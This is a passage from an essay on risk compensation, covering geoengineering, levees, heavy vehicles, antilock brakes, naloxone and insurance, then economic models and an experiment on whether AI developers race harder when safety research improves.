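*Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation* (2019), by Raimi and colleagues, also found that wording matters. Americans who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and so were less supportive of emission cuts. Presenting it as a small part of the solution had less effect. The critics' fear is therefore reasonable if politicians or companies oversell the technology, but just learning that it exists seems to do little harm.

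Cherry and colleagues (2022) ran a laboratory game in which groups of players with differing interests faced a shared climate risk. All groups could invest in emission cuts, and some could also deploy solar geoengineering. Average investment in emission cuts rose when geoengineering was available, the opposite of what critics fear. Players may have seen geoengineering as another danger, since some of them might use more of it than others wanted. However, the players were risking small sums, and no industry was lobbying them.

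These experiments test citizens, but the critics often worry more about politicians. A voter may still support a carbon tax but expect the government to use geoengineering as an excuse to drop it. A survey that records this expectation measures trust in politicians and can't show what politicians would do.

Policymakers can misjudge citizens too. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Talbot Andrews and colleagues had one player in each group act as a policymaker, who decided whether to use geoengineering, while the others acted as citizens and decided how much to contribute to emission cuts. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided using it, even though using it would have made everyone better off. Health officials who delayed recommending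 masks may have made a similar mistake.

Even a government that cared only about the public good might respond to geoengineering by cutting emissions less. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models climate policy under three assumptions: geoengineering does not exist, it exists and will certainly continue once it begins, or it exists but might suddenly stop. In the model, geoengineering initially lowers the carbon tax, which helps fossil fuels. If geoengineering is certain to continue, it also reduces research on green energy and carbon removal. In the main version of the model, geoengineering holds back carbon removal research until atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today.

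A lower carbon tax can make sense if each ton of carbon does less damage. But if geoengineering stopped suddenly, the warming it had prevented would arrive within years, like the flood when a levee breaks. *The Geoengineering Put* finds that an extra ton of carbon can do more harm with geoengineering than without it. A government that lowered its carbon tax and ignored this danger would be overestimating its protection, as many banks did before 2008. Neither the model nor the experiments with citizens can show whether real governments would make that mistake.

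### Are organizations more likely to compensate?

One good reason to expect organizations to compensate more than individuals is that the people who decide are often not the people exposed to the risk. A mayor who allows houses behind a levee brings the city more tax revenue now and will probably have left office before the levee fails. The Natomas case supports this argument, as does the risky lending of banks that expected the government to cover their losses.

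Officials can also become too cautious when they don't face the danger themselves. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for cheaper houses has reason to refuse a development even when its benefits outweigh the risk. Whether officials are more likely to allow too much risk or too little depends on how long the disaster would take to arrive and whether anyone would trace it back to their decision.

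Budgets and targets are another reason institutions may compensate more than individuals do. When a levee makes a field safe enough to build on, a town can use it to meet a housing target, whereas a commuter whose car gets better brakes has no such target to meet. Utilities that hedged against bad weather could also borrow more.

The opposing view is that formal review makes organizations less prone to compensate than drivers are. A driver can speed up within seconds of feeling the tires grip, without having to justify it. A town council has to consider a written proposal, which engineers and residents can oppose, and regulators can refuse permission. A developer that might have to pay for flood damage has reason to consider harm to other people, which a driver can more easily ignore. These checks also take time, so evidence about the protection may arrive before building starts.

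Building patterns in American towns give this view some support. According to Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024), most towns have built little or nothing in flood-prone areas this century, and Louisiana and Florida account for the vast majority of floodplain construction. In New Jersey, more than three-quarters of towns reduced floodplain building after the turn of the century, and around a quarter ended it. Europe's improved preparation for floods also supports this view. But the American figures cover floodplains in general, so they don't show whether the same towns would limit building if they had a new levee.

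Other findings show that review can fail to prevent risk compensation or even contribute to it. Regulators did not stop American banks approved for rescue in 2008 from making riskier loans. Levee accreditation is itself a formal review, and the flood insurance requirement ends when a levee passes.

None of these cases compares organizations and individuals facing the same gain in safety, and individuals differ greatly. Racing drivers responded strongly to better protection, while the Ohio commuters hardly responded to antilock brakes. The evidence suggests that organizations compensate most when they profit from extra output and someone else would bear the loss, but it doesn't support a general rule that they compensate more or less than individuals.

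Formal review helps only if reviewers consider the total risk. In the example, an inspector who checks whether each new house stands behind an approved levee would allow all 300. A planner who asked how much a single flood could destroy would see the figure rise from $20 million to $60 million, and could stop construction or require raised floors. Safety reviewers at an AI company could miss the total risk in the same way if they examined each system separately and ignored how many the company was deploying.

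## When the added risk falls on other people

A developer who builds houses behind a levee keeps the profit and leaves the flood risk to the buyers. Similarly, taxpayers can bear the losses when insured banks take more risk, and Peltzman attributed some pedestrian deaths to safer cars. When the people who choose the risk bear only part of the harm, a safety measure can benefit them and harm others, even if nobody makes a mistake.

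### A model of partly borne harm

Suppose an actor decides how much of a risky activity to do. Call the amount x. The activity brings the actor a benefit B(x) and causes total expected harm H(x), of which the actor bears a share s. The actor chooses x to maximize:

B(x) − s × H(x)

If s is 1, the actor takes all the harm into account. The smaller s is, the more the actor's level of activity exceeds the level that would be best for everyone together.

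Suppose a courier company earns 20x − x² thousand dollars a year from x thousand trips, so each added trip earns less than the one before. Crashes cost the company $10,000 per thousand trips and cost other people $4,000, so the company bears 71% of the harm. It adds trips until the next one would earn no more than it would cost the company in crashes, which happens at 5,000 trips, where 20 − 2x = 10.

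The company then fits a device that halves its own crash costs per trip but cuts other people's by only 20%. Now 20 − 2x = 5, so it makes 7,500 trips:

| Yearly crash costs | Before | Expected at 5,000 trips | Actual at 7,500 trips | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $50,000 | $25,000 | $37,500 | 50% |
| Other people | $20,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 | 200% |
| Total | $70,000 | $41,000 | $61,500 | 71% |

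The company's profit after its own crash costs rises from $25,000 to $56,250, while other people lose $4,000 more than before. A study that measured only total harm would find partial compensation and miss that one group had become less safe.

The device protects the company more than it protects other people. Others are worse off once trips rise by more than 25% (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), but the company would have to double its trips to lose its own safety gain. The device also lowers the company's share of the remaining harm from 71% to 61%, which gives it less reason to limit its trips.

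### Heavier vehicles

Some protection endangers other people even if the person it protects behaves as before. A heavy vehicle shields its occupants in a collision but hits the other vehicle harder. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40 to 50%. They valued the total harm to others at $136 billion a year.

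In a 2011 draft, Anderson and Auffhammer separated the effect of weight from the effect of driving. They used police records from eight states and looked only at what happened after two vehicles collided, so the result can't come from heavy vehicles crashing more often. Drivers of heavy vehicles might still have had more violent crashes. But when the two vehicles weighed the same, crashes between heavy vehicles were no deadlier than crashes between light ones, which suggests that differences in driving don't explain the result.

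In one version of the analysis, an extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by about 0.10 percentage points and lowered it in the heavier vehicle by about the same amount. On those figures, extra weight shifts deaths in two-vehicle crashes from the heavier vehicle to the other one without reducing the total.

The trade looks worse for large vehicles as a class. The economist Michelle White (2004) found in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* that large vehicles cause at least 4.3 extra fatal crashes involving other people for every one that their own occupants avoid. Her count includes pedestrians and cyclists, who get no benefit from a heavier fleet. An analysis by *The Economist*, reported in SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024), found that the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks took more than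 a dozen lives in other vehicles for each life they saved.

These ratios are sensitive to data and method. In a 2002 draft, White put the ratio at 2.6 for light trucks, a group that included pickups and vans, and 0.44 for SUVs. But an SUV occupant died in only 16 of the sampled two-vehicle crashes involving SUVs.

It is much less clear whether people drive heavy vehicles more dangerously because they feel protected. Anderson and Auffhammer cite estimates that light trucks are 13 to 45% more likely than cars to be in multi-vehicle collisions. Feeling safe could explain this, but heavy vehicles also take longer to stop, and careless drivers may prefer them. White suggests it could also be because a given speed feels slower from a higher seat. Only the first explanation is risk compensation, and these crash rates aren't enough to separate it from the others.

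People may also buy heavy vehicles because they feel less safe. White imagines a town with ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $25 if one is heavy and $10 if both are. With only light vehicles, the yearly total is $150. It rises to $190 when 40% of vehicles are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are. Each family that switches gives the remaining owners of light vehicles more reason to switch. The town ends up safer, but the example doesn't include pedestrians or cyclists.

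### Antilock brakes and people outside the car

Antilock brakes produced the opposite pattern from the courier company's device. *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems* (Farmer, Lund and colleagues, 1996) compared cars from the last model year without the brakes with those from the first year in which they were standard. Cars with antilock brakes were significantly more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, especially crashes involving no other vehicle. They were somewhat less likely to be in crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles.

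This contradicts the simple prediction that protected drivers pass risk on to others. The benefit to people outside the car can still fit the model, because brakes protect them directly by stopping the car before it hits them. If the brakes cut the risk to others by 30% and drivers' behavior raised it by 20%, their risk would still fall by 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). It is harder to explain why the occupants fared worse.

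Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in American crashes from 1995 to 2007. Cars with antilock brakes had 9% more fatal crashes in which they ran off the road, but 13% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. The researchers could not explain the increase in run-off-road crashes, and earlier government research had found little evidence that the brakes made drivers more aggressive.

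Kahane and Dang also describe a study in which Harless and Hoffer found that almost all of the early increase in run-off-road crashes was among drivers who had been drinking. Harless and Hoffer suggested that these drivers were especially likely to misuse the brakes. If so, the extra deaths came from confusion and would not count as risk compensation.

The 13% benefit to pedestrians is also uncertain. It disappeared on wet, snowy and icy roads, where the brakes are most likely to activate, so something else about the cars may account for part of the benefit.

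### The dispute over naloxone

The drug naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it quickly. It protects users, but not the people they might steal from to pay for drugs. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) studied American cities as their states passed laws that made naloxone easier to obtain. They reported that opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%, while opioid deaths did not fall on average. They argued that these results are consistent with riskier drug use. Despite the term "moral hazard" in the paper's title, such a response would be risk compensation, because naloxone makes death itself less likely.

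Even if these figures are right, they don't show that anyone became less cautious. Thefts may have risen, at a real loss to the victims, because people saved by naloxone lived to go on using drugs and stealing as before. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from riskier use.

Emergency visits are ambiguous too. According to the health care writer Jan Greene, critics objected that a person who receives naloxone is supposed to go to the hospital afterward, so more visits could mean that the laws were working. They also thought the study period was too short. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalyzed parts of their work and stood by their conclusions. But a study that Rees and colleagues wrote at the same time, using yearly state data, found that the laws substantially reduced deaths.

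In the published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), Doleac and Mukherjee kept the main findings but drew a milder conclusion. They accepted that naloxone has an important role in reducing harm, but warned that it might do little to lower the overall death toll without other measures.

Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, then found incorrect dates for the laws, invalid statistical tests and Google search data whose origin nobody could verify. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that records of opioid-related theft fell almost to zero in 2015, which did not match the original results, and that 15 states lacked hospital data for some quarters. The article includes no reply from Doleac and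 Mukherjee, but other researchers can check these criticisms against the data.

Alexeev's correction leaves little support for the claim that naloxone access encourages riskier use. The effect on theft remains unknown, because the corrected analysis covers only hospital admissions.

### Liability, insurance and direct limits

If the courier company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would make 5,900 trips with the new device instead of 7,500 (20 − 2x = 5 + 3.2). Other people's crash costs would be about $18,900, less than before the company bought the device. Liability law is meant to make those who cause harm pay for it, but on the roads it often falls short. White points out that drivers usually pay only if they were negligent, and that courts apply the same standard of care to heavy and light vehicles. A careful driver of a three-ton truck therefore pays nothing for the extra danger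 its weight creates.

Many drivers could not pay the full cost of a death they caused, even if required to. Anderson and Auffhammer note that the US government valued a life at $5.8 million in 2008 dollars, while only 7% of American families had a net worth above $1 million in 2001.

Suppose the courier's vans harm others only through a rare accident that costs $4 million and has a 0.08% chance of happening per thousand trips. The expected harm is $3,200 per thousand trips. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $400,000, it expects to pay only $320 per thousand trips. Liability then hardly changes its behavior, and it will make 7,340 trips.

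Compulsory insurance can solve this problem if it covers the full $4 million and the premium is $3,200 per thousand trips. The company again makes 5,900 trips. With a flat yearly premium, it makes 7,500, because an extra trip doesn't raise the premium.

American car insurers have often charged something closer to a flat premium. White reports that State Farm charged the same for liability cover on every type of vehicle, and that another insurer charged owners of pickups and SUVs in Missouri less than car owners. Insurers also had little reason to charge for the danger of a fatal crash when 44 states required cover of $25,000 or less per injured person. Doleac and Mukherjee cite research by Cohen and Dehejia (2004), which found that car insurance itself led to a large increase in road deaths.

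Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect customers, require safety practices and refuse cover to those who don't comply (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). According to Trout, insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. The efforts often fail because insurers may underprice risk to win customers or settle for superficial checks.

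Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that governments should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that the developers own together. Competing developers would then share the cost of one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to support strict insurance conditions.

But an insurer can go bankrupt too. If it has $10 billion and insures against a loss of $1 trillion, it can lose at most 1% of that amount, so it has too little reason to charge enough or inspect thoroughly. A government could promise to pay the rest, but this would move the cost to taxpayers and might encourage more risk-taking.

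Direct limits on the risky activity are the only one of these three remedies that still works when the loss is too large for anyone to cover, because they don't depend on anyone's ability to pay afterward. White, for example, suggests lower speed limits for heavy vehicles. Anderson and Auffhammer instead propose taxes, either on gasoline or on each mile driven, with a higher rate for heavier vehicles. A tax collected in advance also works on drivers who could not pay for a death, but anyone willing to pay it can keep taking the risk.

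Regulators have to put a limit in force before the accident, and they may set it at the wrong level. In the courier example, a cap of 5,000 trips would be too strict. Counting the company's earnings and everyone's crash costs, it would leave society $810 a year worse off than the ideal 5,900 trips, while having no cap would leave it $2,560 worse off. A much stricter cap could do more damage than no cap, so regulators still need a rough idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

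## Models of AI developers who respond to better safety

The courier company added trips because its new device lowered the cost of crashes per trip. An AI developer may face a similar choice, since a more capable system earns more but could be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so researchers have used mathematical models to study how developers might respond to better safety. In some of these models, developers lose about a third of the safety gain by taking more risk, while in others they end up in more danger than before.

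### One developer without rivals

The economist Philip Trammell set out one of the simplest models in 2024. People outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which combines how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. At C = 0 the AI poses no risk. Above that, the chance that everyone survives is:

survival = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers this chance, and more safety work raises it for any given C. If everyone survives, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without risky AI than a catastrophe. The catastrophe itself is worth 0. The lab therefore chooses C to maximize:

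e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit added, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops when the two are equal, which gives:

C = S − k

If S is less than k, the lab stays at C = 0.

Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. Safety research then doubles S to 4. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 22% if the lab kept capability at C = 1, but the lab moves to C = 3 and the chance rises to 53%. The offset share is 178%.

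The lab's choice raises its own expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, because the extra capability is worth more to it than the lost safety. But someone who gains just as much from capability and values life without risky AI at 10 would see their expected payoff fall from 6.67 to 6.14.

The effect is so strong because safety work in this model makes added capability less risky. Doubling S lets the lab have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival. If k were 0, the lab would double its capability, and survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. The offset share would be 100%, as in Wilde's theory. When k is positive, the lab more than doubles its capability, so survival falls.

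Safety work can raise survival without reducing the risk added by further capability. If a measure raised survival at C = 1 from 0.61 to 0.78 but did nothing for more capable systems, the lab would stay at C = 1, because it would lose the added safety by going further. The offset share would then be zero.

### Real and imagined gains

The lab acts on what it believes about safety, which may differ from the truth:

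| Situation | True S | S the lab believes | Chosen C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| Real gain that the lab doesn't notice | 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| Real gain that the lab notices | 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| Imagined gain | 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% |

In the last row, the lab believes alignment has improved when it has not. The offset share can't be calculated because the expected reduction in risk is zero, but the chance of catastrophe doubles from 39% to 78%. The lab is also worse off by its own standards, since its true expected payoff falls from 1.21 to 0.89, which is less than the 1 it could have had by building no risky AI. This is mistaken compensation, like that of the banks that relied on protection AIG could not pay for.

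Steady overconfidence has a different effect from an imagined gain. Suppose the lab always believes S is twice its true value. When the true value is 2, the lab chooses C = 3 and survival is 22%. If research doubles the true value to 4, the lab chooses C = 7 and survival falls to 17%. Overconfidence lowers survival both before and after the research, but the research would have reduced survival even if the lab had judged S correctly.

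Research that measures danger can help even where research that reduces it would backfire. If the lab in the last row learns from a test that S is really 2, it returns to C = 1 and survival rises from 22% to 61%.

### A limit on capability

The model so far lets the lab choose any level of capability, however high. Real developers run into limits on money, computer chips and what customers will pay for. Suppose C cannot exceed 3:

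| S | Chosen C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |

As safety work increases, survival falls until the lab reaches its limit, then recovers. It returns to its starting level only when safety work has tripled, from 2 to 6. At S = 8, the offset share has fallen to 71%.

Aviation probably followed this pattern. If airliners crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first aircraft, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once flying was safe enough to attract passengers, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

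The lab's restraint is the gap between its choice and its limit. At S = 2, the lab holds back by 2 units, so it has a lot of room to compensate. At S = 4, it has no restraint left, so any further safety work has its full effect in reducing the danger. Having room to compensate may also help explain why NASCAR drivers responded so strongly to safer cars.

### Adding a rival

Competition changes both the danger and how much restraint labs show. If the example includes a second, identical lab, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the average of the two labs' capabilities, each lab's own choice has only half as much effect on survival, so each chooses C = 2S − k. With S at 2, both labs choose the limit of 3, and the chance of survival is 22%, compared with 61% for a single lab.

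If safety research then doubles S, survival rises to 47% and the offset share is zero. Rivalry has made the situation much worse, but the labs have already abandoned the restraint they could otherwise have given up in response to better safety.

Robert Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 working paper. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version of their model, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

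In the model, each company chooses between safety and performance. The discovery makes a system safer at any level of performance, but it also lets a company build a more powerful system without taking more risk. Companies want to outperform their rivals, so they may use the whole gain for performance.

Companies can't offset safety gains by pursuing more performance once they reach the model's "performance boundary", where further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that small safety gains may have no effect until alignment becomes cheap enough for companies to reach this boundary. After that, each gain makes AI safer. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary.

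Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety gain is very unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In the model, this happens only if the gain applies at every level of performance and the contest between companies takes a particular mathematical form. The group also notes that a safety discovery might help researchers build more powerful systems and so move the boundary, a possible danger the model leaves out.

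### Rival states and risky weapons

Small safety gains do more harm in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where two states race to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state learns more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without danger, so each state has a reason to wait.

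A disaster costs each state 1. Losing the race costs a state less than 1, and Stafford and colleagues call this cost the enmity between the two. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. What the states do depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is:

| Chance of disaster per attempt | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait while one is ahead, then use the weaker version if they draw level |
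| About 17 to 20% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level |
| Below about 17% | Both always use the most powerful version they can |

If research cuts the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 19%, the most powerful version becomes slightly safer, but the states become willing to use it, so the overall chance of disaster jumps. It jumps again when the danger per attempt falls below 17%, because the states then have no restraint left. After that, every further improvement makes disaster less likely.

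When enmity is 0.6, states use the most powerful versions of the technology at levels of danger that would make less hostile states wait. Safety gains therefore begin to help while the technology is still quite dangerous. Even so, more enmity never lowers the overall risk in the model and often raises it.

The jumps occur partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. With many versions, each slightly more powerful than the last, the response would probably be smoother. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behavior that neither would want to abandon, but real rivals might settle on a less safe one.

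If the model is right, researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they have made a powerful weapon much safer. Stafford and colleagues also suggest working on the safety of weaker versions, to give states a reason to prefer them. This is like the measure in the one-lab example that made only modest systems safer.

### When companies hold back together

In the models so far, rivalry pushes developers to take more risk. But two companies that would both lose everything in a disaster also have a reason to restrain each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when that shared interest is strong enough for them to do so.

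In the model, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from a speed of 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Both firms then face a risk of disaster, which may grow as that firm's lead over safety widens. When a firm develops at full speed, its progress adds to its own profits at rate α and reduces its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β.

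The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. If they start level with each other and with safety, the value of each course, relative to current profits, is:

value of pacing = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

value of racing = 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ]

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly growing, risk. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when:

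λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that both firms give up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the danger they avoid. A firm also has to consider what its rival will do, which creates a higher cutoff at (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, patterns of behavior that neither firm could improve on by changing its own plan, and mainly for ones in which firms respond only to current levels of capability and safety. They find three cases:

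- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) up to and including (1 − g)α, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

An alignment breakthrough could push the firms in either direction. Suppose α is 0.4 a year and β is 0.2, and that the hazard is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety:

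| Situation | Hazard (λ) | Safety speed (g) | Cutoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.20 | Racing or pacing |
| Getting ahead of safety becomes less dangerous | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.20 | Racing |
| Safety research speeds up | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Pacing |

If the firms were pacing before, the lower hazard raises their risk of disaster from zero to about 8% a year. If they were already racing, it cuts the risk from about 11% to 8% a year. Here too, a safety gain increases risk only if the firms had been holding back.

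Faster safety research has the opposite effect. Firms that pace themselves can now advance at 0.75 instead of 0.5 without any danger, so they have less to gain from racing. They speed up in response to better safety, but without becoming less safe.

A single discovery that moves safety forward without changing its rate of progress has a more temporary effect. If it puts safety one unit ahead of the firms and g is 0.5, they can race for two years before they catch up with it and face the same choice as before.

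Faster safety research does not guarantee pacing. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as the firms get further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Firms that are already too far ahead also keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### Why labs race

Fudenberg and Koh show when firms would race, but not how much each motive contributes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the motives with a model of three AI labs. The model covers the period after AI can automate machine learning engineering and before it outperforms human scientists in every field.

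In the main scenario, racing labs put half their computing power into making AI more capable. This period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan measures the incentive to race by asking how much safety a lab would need to gain before it accepted one more month of delay. The unit is cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, labs accept the delay if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points, which come from three sources:

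- 0.25 points because profits are worth less if they arrive later.
- 0.50 points because a lab doesn't count the losses that its speed imposes on the other two.
- 7.5 points because a delay reduces its chance of becoming the market leader.

The measured effect of competition for market leadership depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing competition first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs first start to count all the harm from their own speed, the chance falls to 33%, and competition accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The two motives reinforce each other, so no single percentage describes the effect of either one.

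| Contest's share of the gap | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real labs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that share. The 7.5 points are therefore what remains after accounting for the other two motives, and a different assumption about the labs' speed would change that figure.

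The model also shows how the labs respond if safety research becomes more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs did not respond | Share of computing power labs choose for capability research | Actual risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

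The offset share falls in the last row because the labs cannot speed up any further, like companies at Trager's performance boundary.

In this model, a rule about safety reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule about speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to about 4%. Gan likewise criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, for requiring safety audits without limiting how fast companies develop AI.

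### Why the models disagree

The offset share is about 30% in Gan's model and 178% in Trammell's, largely because Gan's labs can speed up less. Gan's racing labs already use half their computing power for research, and raising that to the maximum of 95% shortens the period only from 18 months to 14.6. Trammell's lab, by contrast, can triple its capability.

The type of safety gain matters just as much. The lab in Trammell's model makes only one choice, so the model can't include the faster safety progress that encourages firms to wait in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A real alignment breakthrough might make it less dangerous to get ahead of safety and also speed up later safety research. If both changes in the earlier example happened together, the hazard would be 0.08, between the cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10, so racing and pacing would both be possible, as before the breakthrough.

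Most of these models also hold the developers' own safety work fixed, so it can't be crowded out. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers choose how to divide their computing power between safety and performance. When computing power becomes cheaper, they increase both, and whether a disaster becomes more likely depends on how quickly danger grows with performance. Suppose safety and performance each rise with the square root of the computing power used for them. Cheaper computing power then makes a disaster more likely if doubling a system's performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by more than half, and less likely if it cuts them by less than half.

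In that model, a developer who believes safety is cheap also expects to spend less to reach a given level of safety. A perceived alignment gain could therefore do harm by encouraging the developer to build a more powerful system and put less effort into making it safe.

Regulation can have a similar problem if it covers only part of the industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards that apply only to the specialist can make AI less safe, possibly because the company leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both can make AI safer and more capable than it would be without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

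### What if developers aren't holding back?

The most important objection to applying these models to AI is that developers may already be going as fast as they can. If only money, chips and talent limit them, they cannot respond to better safety by speeding up, so safety research keeps its full benefit. In the one-lab example, a lab that ignored the danger and went straight to C = 3 would have a 22% chance of survival at S = 2. Doubling S would raise that chance to 47%, since C would stay at 3.

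The objection is correct but incomplete, and Trammell largely accepted it for the AI of 2024, which he considered neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he expected restraint to matter more later. A developer that could build an extremely valuable but very dangerous system would have more reason to hold back, and so more restraint to lose when the system began to look safer. Whether developers have reached that point depends on how they actually behave and can't be determined mathematically.

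Some safety research may reduce the danger without weakening any restraint developers show, because it helps them agree on how large the danger is. Suppose ten labs share the same technology, with a true S of 2. Nine of them estimate S correctly and choose C = 1, but the tenth estimates S at 4 and chooses C = 3. If the most advanced system determines everyone's chance of survival, that chance is 22%. If evidence corrected the tenth lab's estimate and it also chose C = 1, the chance would rise to 61%.

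## How AI developers have acted when their systems looked safer

Nobody has measured how AI companies respond when their systems become safer. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which volunteers played the role of AI companies.

### A race between volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid pairs of people online to act as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

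A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

These maximums made a big difference to what players could expect to earn. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would average 61 points with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and only 7 with 90%. But the 338 people in the main analysis chose much the same way at every level:

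| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Chance of a setback for a winner who chose this way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. If we treat the lower maximum as a safety improvement, the offset share is about zero. The comparison could have revealed strong compensation, because if players in the 60% group had always chosen unsafe development, they would have faced more danger than the 90% group did.

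The 10% group is less informative. Its players chose unsafe development somewhat more often, which gives an offset share of about 3% relative to the 60% group, but the share could not have exceeded 16% even if they had chosen unsafe development every time. The researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices was not significant after they adjusted for nationality and other traits.

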